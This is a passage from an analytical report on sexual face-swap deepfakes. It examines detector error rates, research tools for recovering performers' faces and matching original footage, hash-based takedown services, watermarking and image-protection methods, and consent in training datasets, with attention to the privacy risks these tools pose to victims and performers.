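The 95% in this example is generous. *CivicBench* (2026), which tests detectors of generated video on political footage, found that published detectors and those built to resist attacks flagged between 10.6% and 37% of genuine clips as fake at the thresholds their developers had set. If 1% of clips were fake, at most 9% of flagged clips would be fake at the lower error rate and at most 3% at the higher one, even if the detector caught every fake.

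With the strict threshold that Miyachi and Uys report, BitMind's detector would catch 24 of the 100 fakes and miss the other 76. It would also flag 99 genuine videos, so about 20% of the videos it flagged would be fake. Their figures come from videos that somebody had already found suspicious, and ordinary uploads may be easier to classify.

These results are a reason not to let a detector's score trigger the automatic removal of a video. But as with membership inference, a flag is much more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose a woman reports that a video isn't of her, and half of such reports turn out to be about fakes. A flag from the 95% detector then raises the chance that the video is fake from 50% to 95%. On a site devoted to deepfakes, where almost everything is fake, a flag adds hardly any information.

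The lack of a flag can be more misleading. If BitMind's detector, at the strict setting, doesn't flag the video the woman reported, the chance that the video is fake falls only from 50% to about 43%. A police officer who took the result as proof that the video was genuine would be making a serious mistake that would harm the woman.

### A correct verdict and the people in the video

The woman in that example already knows she never took part in the scene. A correct verdict helps her convince an employer or a platform, but it doesn't show what material the maker used.

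Detection also can't establish consent. If a film-maker puts an actor's face on a stunt double with the agreement of both, a good detector should still flag the result as a face-swap. It should pass an untouched GirlsDoPorn video as genuine, although the women in it were deceived or coerced. A platform that relied on the detector alone to decide what to remove would take down the first video and keep the second.

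A better detector may not be any more useful for identifying whose face or body a video shows. *Media Intelligence Platform* reports that many detectors learn to recognise the people in their training videos instead of the traces of manipulation, and then perform badly on other collections. Developers therefore try to stop detectors from relying on identity. The resulting score applies to the face image and does not identify anyone, so a performer who wants the video removed would still have to show that the body is hers.

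## Recovering the original faces and finding the original footage

Viewers can usually tell whose face a swap shows, because that is the point of making it, but not who was in front of the camera. That person is the performer in a sexual face-swap, or the swindler in a video-call fraud that uses the face of the victim's boss.

The technical problem is the same in both cases, but engineers have often treated it as a way to find an offender. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, write that recovering the overwritten face could help trace "the potential perpetrator". With a sexual face-swap, it would more likely lead the police to someone who doesn't know the video exists and has good reason to complain about it herself.

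An investigator can look for traces of the performer's face in the swapped one, or look for the original video.

### Why traces of the performer remain

Cheng and colleagues begin with a case in which recovery would be impossible. Suppose x_B and x_C are pictures of two different performers with the same pose, expression and lighting. A flawless swap would remove everything that distinguishes them, so that

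F(x_A, x_B) = F(x_A, x_C)

If a face-swap removed all information about the performer's identity, nobody could work back from the result to the right performer. The researchers argue that existing methods never remove all of it. Developers train these methods against face-recognition networks, which only approximate what makes a face recognisable, so some of the performer's identity remains in the result.

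Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrate another reason in *FACETRACER*. They ran a network meant to measure only facial expression on generated pictures of six invented people with nearly the same expression. A simple classifier could tell the six apart more than 99% of the time from those measurements alone. Software that copies a performer's expression therefore tends to copy some of her own facial features as well.

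Most software also leaves the edges of the head unchanged. Zhang and colleagues mapped the areas their tracing tool relied on, which included the hair, the shape of the face and the forehead. The performer who found her own video through a face search had also been recognisable by her cheekbones, brow and chin.

Even an imperfect swap can prevent recovery of the original face, though. If compression alters the picture more than the choice of performer does, the difference between x_B and x_C is lost in practice. Diffusion models that blank out the old face before generating a new one probably also leave fewer traces of it.

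### Rebuilding the face

To train IDRetracor, Cheng and colleagues chose one person and used four published single-image methods to put that person's face onto pictures of 4,636 other people. This gave them 600,000 swaps, each with a known original.

Given a swapped face, a classifier estimates which of the four methods produced it and outputs four weights, ω₁ to ω₄. A second network redraws the face. It has four sets of filters, δ₁ to δ₄, and combines them according to the weights:

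δ = ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + ω₃δ₃ + ω₄δ₄

This lets one network undo face-swaps made by several methods. The researchers trained it by comparing the redrawn face with the real one, using both pixels and identity embeddings. They also included genuine pictures of the depicted person, which the network learned to return almost unchanged. Without these, it might turn an authentic photograph into a picture of a stranger.

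They tested it on 1,301 people who were not in the training data. The swapped faces had an average identity similarity of 0.11 to the original faces, and the rebuilt faces had 0.65. A second face-recognition network, not used in training, gave 0.14 and 0.70. When the researchers searched for the rebuilt face among 1,000 people, the right person came first 85.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% when they searched for the swapped face.

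The main drawback is that each depicted person needs a separate model. This might be practical for an actress who appears in hundreds of videos, or for a woman who reports a video and can supply plenty of photographs, but it would be slow for the thousands of others. Cheng and colleagues also used the same four swapping methods for training and testing, so an investigator can't predict from their results how well the approach would work on a fifth.

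The researchers checked their results by swapping the depicted person's face back onto the reconstructed one, which produced nearly the same swap as the original. An investigator who knew the swapping method could use this check to reject a bad reconstruction. Passing the check is weaker evidence that a reconstruction is right, because several different faces might produce almost the same swap.

*DFREC* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that rebuilds both faces without needing a new model for each person depicted. The tool first estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to the depicted person's face. One network uses the likely pixels to redraw that face and separates out features that seem to belong to the performer. A second network rebuilds the performer's face. It hides half of the picture, starting with the areas that show the depicted person most strongly, then fills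 in the hidden half using the visible surroundings and the performer's features.

The tool recovered faces better from celebrity photographs than from videos. On the photographs, which had been altered with three related swapping methods, similarity to the performer rose from 0.23–0.32 in the swaps to 0.70–0.76 in the rebuilt faces. On the videos, which were mainly news broadcasts, it rose only from 0.35–0.43 to 0.50–0.54. All these figures may be too high, because the researchers used the same face-recognition network to train the tool and to score it.

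Part of the resemblance also comes from guesswork. In one experiment, the tool scored 0.54 for resemblance when it filled in the face from the surroundings alone, and 0.72 when the performer's features were added. A face invented to fit the performer's hairline and jaw can look quite like her without being evidence of who she is.

The tool performed worse whenever Yu and colleagues tested it on a swapping method missing from its training data. In the worst case, the similarity dropped from 0.70 to 0.45. All three methods in this experiment came from a single research paper, so an unrelated method could well cause a larger drop.

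Yu and colleagues also report a "recovery accuracy" of 98% to 100%, but this measures how often the tool correctly labels a picture as real or fake, based on whether the rebuilt face differs from the input. A tool could score 100% while rebuilding the wrong person every time. Their description of the rebuilt faces as "non-repudiable" evidence is much too strong.

### Recognising the performer without rebuilding her face

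FaceTracer, which Zhang and colleagues built for fraud cases, computes an identity embedding of the original face directly, without reconstructing a picture of it. An ordinary face-recognition network would mostly detect the identity of the face that viewers see, so FaceTracer adds a module trained to remove that identity and keep what is left. The tool can use a reference photograph of the person whose face was swapped in, which is usually available in a sexual face-swap case, but it also works with a blank image instead.

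The software then compares the embedding with those of known people and picks the closest:

best match = the person n for whom cos(e(y), e_n) is largest

Here e(y) is the embedding that FaceTracer extracts from the swapped face, and e_n is the stored embedding of person n.

The researchers trained a separate version of the model for each of four swapping methods and tested it on new swaps made with the same method. With a reference photograph, the model ranked the right person first in 98% to 99% of cases. When it had no reference photograph in training or in use, it did so in 92% to 99%. An ordinary face-recognition network did so in less than 0.1%, about the same as guessing.

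FaceTracer also worked better on unfamiliar face-swapping methods than the tools that redraw the face. A version trained on one method ranked the right person first for 92.8% of 1,000 images made with six methods. It was less accurate on the two methods that don't explicitly separate identity from expression and pose, one of which is a diffusion model. It also performed poorly on single frames of low-resolution video, although averaging the results from several frames helped considerably.

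These scores may partly reflect the choice of test pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe their test collection, CelebA-HQ, as having 30,000 identities, but it is generally known to have 30,000 photographs of far fewer people. If many of the "identities" were single photographs, the tool may sometimes have matched a swap to the picture it was made from, which is easier than recognising a person across different pictures.

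None of these three projects tested its tool on sexual footage. Every search covered a group of at most 2,000 people that included the right person.

### Ten wrong names in a gallery of ten million

A police force or a commercial face-search company might hold a gallery of ten million faces. Suppose its software is good enough to produce only one false match per million comparisons. Comparing one recovered face with the whole gallery would still produce

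10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

false matches on average. If the performer is in the gallery and the software finds her too, ten of the eleven names on the list are wrong. If she isn't in it, all of them are. At the same error rate, a gallery of 2,000 would produce a false match in only about one search in 500, so success in a test of that size reveals little about a search of ten million.

A false-match rate of one in a million is also optimistic for a face that software has mostly overwritten. At one in 10,000, the list would contain 1,000 wrong names.

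Zhang and colleagues assume that the police already have the culprit's face on file, and they suggest rejecting any match below a similarity threshold. The assumption is reasonable for some fraudsters but not for performers, who have no reason to be in a police database. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as in membership inference.

Other evidence helps more. If a tattoo, a recognisable set or an approximate date narrows the search to 2,000 people, the same software becomes useful again. Even then, investigators should treat a match only as a lead, because the list includes strangers who could be wrongly linked to pornography.

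### Matching the footage

A face-swap usually leaves the performer's body, the furniture, the camera movements and the order of the shots unchanged, and software can use these details to find the original video. The original is better evidence than a rebuilt face because it shows what the performer really looks like. It may also come with a title, a date and the name of a producer who kept the performer's contract.

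Converting a video to another format changes almost every byte of the file, so an exact fingerprint of the file no longer matches. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like instead. In one simple version, software shrinks a frame to 8 × 8 grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. To compare two frames, it counts the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance:

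d(a, b) = the number of positions i at which a_i ≠ b_i

If the face fills four of the 64 squares, replacing it changes only a few bits, and the rest still describe the body and the room. In a close-up, the face may fill half the frame, so the match is more likely to fail.

Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformer Based Video Hashing Retrieval*, had a network learn the code. Their system, ViTHash, treats each original video and the fakes made from it as a group, and training reduces

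L = average distance within groups + average of (1 − distance between groups)

with distances measured as the share of bits that differ. A new fake should then get a code close to that of its original and far from all the others.

Black, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *VPN*, borrowed a method from text search for their Video Provenance Network. For each second or so of video, one network computes a list of numbers from the pictures and another from the sound. The software assigns each list to the nearest of 100,000 standard patterns, which act as words. It can then look up which videos contain the same "words" as the query, giving more weight to rare ones:

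relevance = sum over the query's words of (occurrences in the video × rarity)

Finally, it compares the order of the words in the 200 best candidates, since a copy should have them in the same sequence.

*VADER*, a later system by Black, Jenni and colleagues (2023), splits video into segments of about three seconds and merges neighbouring ones that look alike, which can halve the index without making the search less accurate. After finding a match, it lines up the two videos and maps where they differ.

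| System | What the researchers searched for | Videos in the collection | Original ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTHash | Face-swapped videos | Fewer than 400 | 96.3% |
| ViTHash | Face-swapped videos | 590 | 99.4% |
| ViTHash | Face-swapped videos | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Video Provenance Network | 501 face-swapped clips | 100,000 | 91.2% |
| Video Provenance Network | 276 genuine clips at reduced quality | 100,000 | 91.8% |
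| VADER | Professionally edited clips, without face-swaps | About 60,000 | About 97% |
| VADER | Shortened clips at reduced quality | 60,000 | 76.6% |

The two findings for the Video Provenance Network are the most informative, because they suggest that replacing a face hardly affects the search. Although the network was trained without face-swaps, it returned the original among the first 100 results for 99.8% of the swapped clips, few enough for a person to look through in an afternoon.

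Searching this collection was easier than its size suggests, however, because only 1,131 of the 100,000 videos came from the same source as the face-swaps. The others came from a sound-recognition dataset, and most probably looked nothing like an actor talking to a camera. A large index of pornography would contain many more videos that resemble one another.

ViTHash's near-perfect scores need a bigger qualification, because its training data included the original videos. The tests show that it can recognise new fakes of footage it was trained on, but not that it can search a new archive. Within that limit, the method of manipulation made little difference. When Pei and colleagues trained it on one type of manipulation and tested it on others, it found the right original at least 98.6% of the time. It tended to fail when two originals had almost the same background and pose, which is likely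 to be a problem when a producer films many scenes in one room.

VADER's results are only indirect evidence about face-swaps, because its test clips had other kinds of edits, such as added or removed objects and changed colours. Its map of differences would be valuable in a face-swap case, because differences marked only around the face would show exactly what somebody changed. But the two videos have to be aligned first. VADER aligned the edited clips to within a tenth of a second 54% of the time and to within a second 81% of the time. Repeated movements can cause VADER to misalign the videos. In one clip of a person in front of waves, this led it to wrongly mark the person's hand as edited.

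All of these systems can find only what is in their index. Black and colleagues envisage trusted databases kept by news organisations and publishers, but tracing a sexual face-swap requires an index of sexual videos. The closest existing index is probably Takedown Piracy's collection of codes, which covers the company's clients. It is much less likely to include a film from the 1970s, an amateur recording or a stolen private video, so performers who never had a studio's support are the hardest to help.

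A failed search is also ambiguous. The original may be missing from the index, the editing may have been too heavy for a match, or there may never have been an original, as with nudified photographs and wholly generated scenes.

### StopNCII and images that already exist

Hash matching already helps people get intimate images removed without showing them to anyone. StopNCII is a free service run by the British charity SWGfL. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, a person selects an image or video on their own phone or computer, which computes a hash and sends only that. Participating platforms look for matching files on their systems and remove any that break their rules on intimate image abuse.

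According to SWGfL, a match goes to moderation before the platform acts. This matters because two different pictures can have similar hashes.

StopNCII can't stop a face-swap that nobody has reported yet. Its software computes the hash from the finished picture, so the person depicted can't submit a hash before the picture exists or if she has never seen it. *STOPNCII Tool Process*, a guide from the sex workers' support group SWOP Behind Bars, says users must have access to the image. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* makes the same point about intimate photographs that someone else holds. Hashing the holiday photograph that supplied the face wouldn't help, because the sexual video looks nothing like it.

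Once she has found a copy, participating platforms can use its hash to block later uploads, but a site devoted to deepfakes has no reason to participate. If the maker puts her face into a different video, she has to start again by finding that one.

A performer, by contrast, may have the original video before anyone misuses it. If she hashed it, a loose enough match could catch every swap made from it, whichever face the maker used. But the same match would also flag the authorised copies she sells, so a moderator would have to compare the faces. A stricter match would miss some swaps.

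### Finding performers without exposing them

A tool that helps a performer find misused videos of herself can also reveal to other people that she is a performer. Qin, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Did They Consent to That?*, interviewed 52 adults in Europe who share intimate images, 24 of them sex workers. Half of the participants left out or removed identifying details, most often their faces or tattoos, and some also edited their backgrounds. Software that recognises a body or a room could identify them despite these precautions.

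Only three of the 52 people interviewed had already heard of digital fingerprinting. After hearing an explanation, some were enthusiastic because it could help them find stolen images and the people who shared them. Others were wary, and one asked, "What if it could be traced back to me?" Qin and colleagues add that attackers have recovered partial information about an image from its perceptual hash, and that false matches could distress people by wrongly indicating that someone had shared an image of them.

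The interviews took place in 2022 and covered intimate images in general, so they can't show how performers feel about tracing face-swaps. The fear is well founded, though, because earlier studies that Qin and colleagues cite describe sex workers who suffered financially and were put in danger after stolen images revealed their work to people they had hidden it from.

Zhang and colleagues propose safeguards for FaceTracer. The database would hold only identity embeddings, not photographs, and only trusted bodies such as the police would use it. They also list privacy techniques, such as adding carefully chosen noise, that could make the stored data harder to misuse.

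Storing embeddings is better than storing photographs, but it doesn't make people anonymous. Software recognises faces by comparing embeddings, so anyone who obtained the database could check a colleague's portrait against it. Zhang and colleagues also tried to rebuild faces from the identity information that FaceTracer extracts. This didn't work reliably on people outside the training data, but they plan to continue.

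Giving only the police access may reassure a company that has lost money to fraud, but it is less reassuring to sex workers, some of whom could be prosecuted or lose custody of a child because of their work. In a fraud case, the police are identifying a suspect, and there is an obvious public interest in naming him. A performer has usually done nothing to justify a search for her name, and a gallery large enough to find her would amount to a register of people who have appeared in pornography.

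Footage matching carries less risk because it returns a video instead of a legal name, and an investigator can often prove that a video is a face-swap without learning who the performer is. But the original video shows her face and may include her stage name.

A safer arrangement would let the performer start the search herself. She would supply her own photograph or video, and the software would look for matches among known face-swaps. This would also produce fewer false matches. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, comparing her face once with each of the roughly 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes once held would produce 0.04 false matches on average, compared with ten in the gallery of ten million. The service would have to check that people search only for themselves, since an employer or a former partner could otherwise run the same search with her photograph.

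## Marking and protecting images before they are misused

Some details that survive in a finished face-swap by accident, such as the performer's cheekbones or the wallpaper behind her, can help trace its source material. Someone who publishes a picture can also deliberately add a hidden mark that software can read later, a small change that confuses face-swapping software, or a signed record of where the picture came from.

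Most of these measures work for only one of the two people in a swap. A mark in the destination footage can carry over into the finished video with the pixels around it. The source face reaches the video only through a model's parameters or an identity embedding, and few hidden marks survive that process.

### Marks that pass through training

A digital watermark is a string of bits (zeros and ones) that one network hides in a picture and another network reads. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) trained the two networks together, penalizing misread bits and differences between the marked picture and the original. They then hid the same 100 bits in every picture of a training set and trained ordinary image generators on it.

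The generators' own pictures contained the mark. The reading network got 98% or 99% of the bits right in most tests and 93% in the worst one. Two older, hand-designed methods of hiding data scored 51% and 53%, about the same as guessing. The network still read at least 75% of the bits correctly on average after JPEG compression at quality 50, or after cropping a picture from 128 pixels across to 86.

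Yu and colleagues designed this method for developers, who could give each released model its own code and later work out which one had made a picture. The code identifies the model but not the person whose face appears in the picture. Most of the generators made faces, bedrooms or cats from random noise, whereas a face-swap starts from existing images. One generator did turn existing pictures of horses into zebras, and its output kept 99% of the code's bits. A developer might therefore be able to mark a general face-swapping model this way, but someone who builds a tool for sexual images has no reason to.

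The person depicted needs a mark that she can add to her own pictures and that works no matter who trains the model. *FakeTracer* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes one for per-person autoencoders. (FaceTracer is the unrelated tool for identifying performers.) The researchers first tested the idea with visible marks, drawing a blue circle on the tip of the nose and a red circle at a random place in every training picture of one person. The trained model drew faces with the blue circle but without the red one. The decoder had learned to draw the blue circle along with the nose because its position on the face never changed.

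FakeTracer replaces the circles with two fainter traces. The sustainable trace is a pattern that keeps its position on the face and encodes eight bits. The erasable trace is a set of pixel changes unrelated to the face, so the model doesn't learn them. A genuine marked photograph contains both traces, a fake made from such photographs contains only the sustainable one, and an unmarked photograph contains neither. Without the erasable trace, the software would classify a woman's own marked photographs as fakes.

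The researchers trained models for six pairs of people, with about 4,000 pictures of each person, and marked only the pictures of the person depicted. FakeTracer recognised 95% of the fakes, while Yu and colleagues' mark detected none in the same test. This is probably because Sun and colleagues prepared their mark with a small autoencoder that imitates the swapping process. When they left this step out, the share of bits read correctly fell from 94% to 58%. With a widely used face-swapping program, FakeTracer recognised 87% of the fakes.

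It also called 16% of genuine pictures fake, which is a lot.

### The chance of a false match

A reading network always returns a string of bits, even from a picture that has no mark. If each bit then matches the expected one with a probability of one half, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least k of n bits is

P = (C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. FakeTracer treats the sustainable trace as present if at least six of the eight bits match. There are 28 ways to match exactly six bits, 8 ways to match seven and 1 way to match all eight, so

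P = (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 14.5%

This is close to the measured 16%, so most of the false alarms probably come from the shortness of the code.

A longer code makes false matches much less likely. Yu and colleagues require 75 of 100 bits to match, and an unmarked picture has about a 2.8 in ten million chance of reaching that threshold. The threshold is still too low for a large platform. Comparing ten million unmarked uploads with the codes of 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 false matches on average. Requiring 85 bits would reduce that number to about 0.002 and still detect most marked pictures, which usually match 98 or 99 bits.

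These figures assume that the bits behave like independent coin tosses, but a real reading network may produce some strings more often than others. It is also unclear whether a face-swapping autoencoder can carry 100 bits. Sun and colleagues list a larger message and a less visible trace as future work. Their marked pictures scored 0.89 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.99 for the mark that failed.

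### Marks in the destination footage

A mark in the destination footage doesn't have to get through training. It only has to survive the redrawing of the face.

*Robust Identity Perceptual Watermark Against Deepfake Face Swapping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark derived from the face itself. The software computes an identity embedding, reduces it to 64 or 128 bits, encrypts them and hides them in the picture. To check a picture later, it reads the hidden code and compares it with a new code computed from the face in the picture. A mismatch suggests somebody has replaced the face. The check doesn't require the original picture or advance knowledge of the code it should contain.

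The paper uses "victim" for the person the code identifies, who in a sexual face-swap is the performer. Marking a holiday photograph in the same way would do little to help the person in it, because the identity embedding made from the photograph is very unlikely to carry the hidden bits into the video.

The researchers trained the system with one face-swapping method and tested it on that method and seven others. In images 256 pixels across, the system read 95.2% of the bits correctly, while three earlier watermarks designed to survive editing averaged 55% to 76%. The right person was the top match for the recovered code in 96.6% of cases, but in only 77% for one diffusion model.

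Comparing the codes worked least well on a face-swap method that the researchers suspect leaves too much of the original identity in the face. What remains of that identity makes the old and new codes more alike, so a poor swap can be harder to flag this way, even though the performer is easier to recognise in it.

Newer systems store more than an identity. *All in One* (Wu, Wang and Guo, 2026) hides the positions of 68 facial points in the image, together with a 16-bit identifier. After a swap, the points that software detects in the picture no longer match the hidden positions. Comparing the two sets separately around the eyes, nose and mouth shows which parts have changed. The average distance between the two sets separated altered pictures from ordinary compressed or blurred ones with an AUC of 94%.

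*All in One* and the identity watermark both use pictures with one face each. In *Whether, Which, and Whose*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a separate 15-bit code in every face in a group picture. They trained one network to read the codes under all conditions and another to fail on swapped faces. If the first network can read a face's code and the second can't, that face is probably a swap. The average AUC was 91%. The method could be useful for sexual footage of several people, where ordinary detectors lose accuracy.

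A watermark can even store the original face so that it can be rebuilt after a swap. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Face Content Recovery via Tamper-Resilient Versatile Watermarking*, describe VeriFi, a system that compresses the face to 1,024 numbers and hides them in the picture. Hiding the pixels directly would take far too much space. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, calculate that older methods could need 589,824 bits for one small colour picture. After a swap, one VeriFi network reads the numbers and rebuilds a rough face, and another adds detail using the undamaged parts of the picture.

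The VeriFi researchers compared their method with DFREC, which rebuilds faces without relying on a mark. On celebrity photographs altered with two face-swapping methods, VeriFi's improvement over DFREC was equivalent to reducing the average squared pixel error by a factor of four to five. VeriFi is also better suited as evidence, because it reads stored information about the face, while DFREC relies partly on guesswork. But the researchers scored the rebuilt faces on pixel accuracy and general realism, which doesn't show whether face-recognition software would identify the right person.

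| System | Source | What it hides | Tested on | Bits read correctly afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity perceptual watermark | Wang and colleagues | 128 bits derived from the face | Eight face-swapping methods | 95.2% |
| LIDMark | Wu and colleagues | 16-bit identifier and 68 facial points | Five methods, one of which restyles the whole picture | 97.5% |
| DAWF | Zhang and colleagues | 15 bits in each face | Four face-swapping methods | 99.7% |
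| VeriFi | Yu and colleagues | 100 bits and a compressed face | Two face-swapping methods | 90.5% and 99.6% |

If LIDMark reads 97.5% of bits correctly and the errors are independent, it reads the whole 16-bit code correctly in only about two-thirds of pictures. The real share should be higher, because the errors probably cluster in the hardest pictures. A single wrong bit may produce somebody else's identifier, so a longer code with spare bits for correcting errors would be safer.

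All four projects tested still pictures, and none used sexual footage. Wu's team and the VeriFi team both leave video to future work. A mark spread over a whole frame may well be easier to preserve than these figures suggest, because a face-swap usually changes only part of the frame.

A code that leads to the performer's name is as dangerous to her as a gallery of performers' faces, and anyone with the reading software could use VeriFi to see her real face. But the code doesn't have to identify her. Wu and colleagues compute their identifier from the picture's file name, and a film producer could similarly use a scene number. An investigator would then learn which video was misused and which company to contact.

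A producer could put a different code in each customer's copy of a video. A face-swap made from that copy would then be traceable to the buyer, who might also have made the face-swap. Pirated copies would weaken the link between buyer and maker. None of the four projects tried this method, but it is the only use of a watermark discussed here that might identify the person responsible.

### Photographs that software misreads

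Another kind of protection is meant to make the swap fail. Most earlier attempts added faint noise to a picture, but face-recognition networks learn to ignore small pixel differences, so the noise hardly changes their identity embeddings. Some also protect only the picture that receives the new face, which doesn't help the person whose face is used, because the maker can put her face in another video.

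ID-Eraser, the system that Luo and colleagues developed, instead protects the source face. It computes the photograph's identity embedding, f, and changes it:

f′ = f + α × Δ

Here Δ is a change that a small network computes, and α controls its size. A generator then redraws the photograph using f′. Training reduces the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and redrawn photographs, while other losses penalise visible differences. The woman's friends should still recognise her in the result, but a face-recognition network should classify her as someone else. During training, the software also crops, rotates, resizes and blurs the pictures so that the protection can survive these edits.

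Face-recognition software still picked the right person from the protected photographs 30% of the time, the lowest rate among the methods compared. When Luo and colleagues used the protected photographs in five face-swapping models, the average identity similarity fell to 0.504. Tencent's commercial face-comparison service gave the protected photographs a similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.76 without protection.

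It is hard to tell from these numbers whether a viewer would still recognise the woman in the video. Some of the most realistic swaps in the tests by Shchekotov and colleagues scored even lower. Those tests used a different recognition network, so the scores aren't comparable, but a score of 0.504 doesn't guarantee safety. A swap in which people recognise her but software doesn't might even be worse for her, because a face search would be less likely to find it.

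ID-Eraser probably has little effect on an autoencoder trained for one person or on an adapter, because both learn from how the training pictures look, and the protected pictures still look like the person.

### Signed records under the C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. A camera or editing program records how it made the file, along with a cryptographic hash, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the content. It then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public certificate. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record that refers to the earlier one.

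Leica released a camera with C2PA signing in 2023. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to generated images in 2024, and Google added signing to the camera of its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. By 2026 a new photograph could carry its history from the moment it was taken, if every program and website that handled it preserved the record. Legal duties to label synthetic content give mainstream companies another reason to adopt the standard.

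A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the scene is real. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it hadn't captured.

Like other metadata, the record doesn't pass into a face-swap with the pixels, so a video made from a signed interview will have no record. Its absence is weak evidence as long as so many genuine files lack one too. The standard allows for lost metadata by letting a publisher hide a watermark in the picture that leads to a stored copy of the record, though this again depends on the watermark surviving.

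C2PA is most useful to people who want to show what they did. A film-maker with everyone's consent could publish a face-swap whose record lists both the interview and the stunt scene. A performer could keep a signed and dated original of her video. If the person depicted or an investigator found that original, it would be much stronger evidence than a detector's score that the later video is fake. A performer who works under a stage name would need to keep her legal name and address out of the record.

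### Which measures work against which designs

| Measure | Per-person autoencoder | Single-image swap | Adapter on a general image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeTracer marks in pictures of the person depicted | Can reveal the fake if enough training pictures carry them | No effect | Untested |
| ID-Eraser | Probably little effect | Can weaken the likeness | Probably little effect |
| Watermark in the destination footage | Likely to survive outside the face, but untested | Can identify the performer or the video | No destination footage to mark |
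| Artificial fingerprint in a developer's training data | Failed in the one test, with one person's pictures marked | Might identify the model, but untested | Might identify the generator, but untested |
| C2PA record | Can document the originals | Can document the originals | Can document the training pictures |

No single, simple protection covers the person depicted against both designs in the first two rows. She would need FakeTracer for one and ID-Eraser for the other, and she can't know which design a maker will use. Nobody seems to have tested whether both tools work in the same photograph, and ID-Eraser's redrawing could damage a trace already in it.

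Unlike face-swapping, nudifying alters the victim's own photograph and leaves much of it in the result, so an ordinary watermark has a fair chance of surviving. VeriFi's watermark kept 97% of its bits after a general image generator repainted part of a picture. Such a watermark could link the altered image to the original photograph and show that somebody had changed it, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making the image.

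### Old photographs and other people's cameras

Very few photographs already online carry any of these marks, and nobody can add them to copies that other people have saved. Marking new images will not make the facesets that members of MrDeepFakes shared any less usable.

FakeTracer can still detect fakes when some of the training pictures are unmarked. It detected 80% of them when Sun and colleagues marked three-quarters of the training pictures, and 58% when they marked half. It also wrongly flagged 16% of genuine pictures, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by about six with full marking, five with three-quarters and less than four with half. They didn't test smaller shares, and anyone who began marking her photographs now would start with a share close to zero.

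The share of marked pictures would rise as a person published new ones, so marking helps most with people who aren't well known yet. A girl who becomes an actor in ten years might have mostly marked footage by then. A single-image swap removes this advantage because the maker needs only one unprotected photograph.

The second objection is that other people also take and post images of us. Broadcasters own an actor's interviews, a school publishes the class photograph, and friends upload pictures from a party. A pupil can also photograph a classmate, and no protection the classmate applies to her own pictures will affect that photograph.

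The best solution is for platforms and publishers to mark the images. Social networks already process every upload, so they could add a watermark then, even to pictures of people who have never heard of the technique. Broadcasters could do the same when they put interviews online. This would cover far more pictures than asking people to mark their own, and it wouldn't make potential victims responsible for their own protection.

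But platforms would have to agree on who may read the marks, and if a mark contained an unencrypted code based on a person's face, platforms could use it to track that person from site to site. Applying ID-Eraser to every upload would disrupt harmless uses of face recognition, such as sorting family photographs. None of these measures would protect a picture that goes straight from a classmate's phone into face-swapping software.

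Both objections are weaker for destination footage. A studio or an independent performer usually controls the first release of a new video and can mark every copy before selling it. They can also mark the copies of old videos that they still sell, but not pirated copies. Watermarking therefore looks more practical for performers than for the people whose faces are taken, though its developers rarely mention performers.

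## Consent and record-keeping for datasets and shared models

Watermarks and signed records can show where a picture came from, but not whether the people in it agreed to its use. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that whether a sexual image is harmful depends on consent rather than authenticity. Somebody therefore has to record consent separately from the picture, and the people best placed to do so are those who collect training pictures, publish the datasets or host the finished models.

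### Actors who agreed to a face-swap

For its 2020 detection contest, Facebook paid 3,426 people to appear in videos. They agreed to be part of a machine-learning dataset and to let software alter their faces. Dolhansky and colleagues collected 48,190 videos of them in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, about 38 days of footage.

The researchers swapped these people's faces with one another's, so the people whose faces were replaced had also consented. The exceptions were the internet deepfakes in the hidden test set.

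Dolhansky and colleagues compared their dataset with seven earlier ones. In four of the seven, nobody had agreed to take part. One of these four is FaceForensics++, the training data for all nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested in 2026. For DeeperForensics, another of the seven, 100 people had agreed to the use of their faces. Its makers put those faces onto the bodies of people in internet videos, apparently without those people's consent, and may have had no right to use the videos.

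Getting consent doesn't require a huge budget. Facebook can pay thousands of people more easily than a university can, but a smaller dataset from Google used 28 paid actors.

### What auditors found in scraped collections

Most large image collections come from scraping, in which software copies pictures from websites and nobody asks the people pictured for consent. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, listed six well-known examples, the largest with more than 300 million pictures, and recorded zero images with consent in each.

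They also examined ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that helped start the current boom in AI, and found photographs that voyeurs had taken on beaches and elsewhere. Using a face-search service, they could easily identify people in such pictures, most of them women. The people identified included teachers, medical staff and professors.

Some dataset makers relied on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photographer's work. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy. The licence covers copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and doesn't show that the person photographed consented to the photo or its reuse.

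Later collections were much larger. LAION-5B, released in March 2022, listed billions of links to captioned web images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that it included more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. A cleaned version was released in August 2024. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the 29 months before then, developers had used the original to train image generators that people still use.

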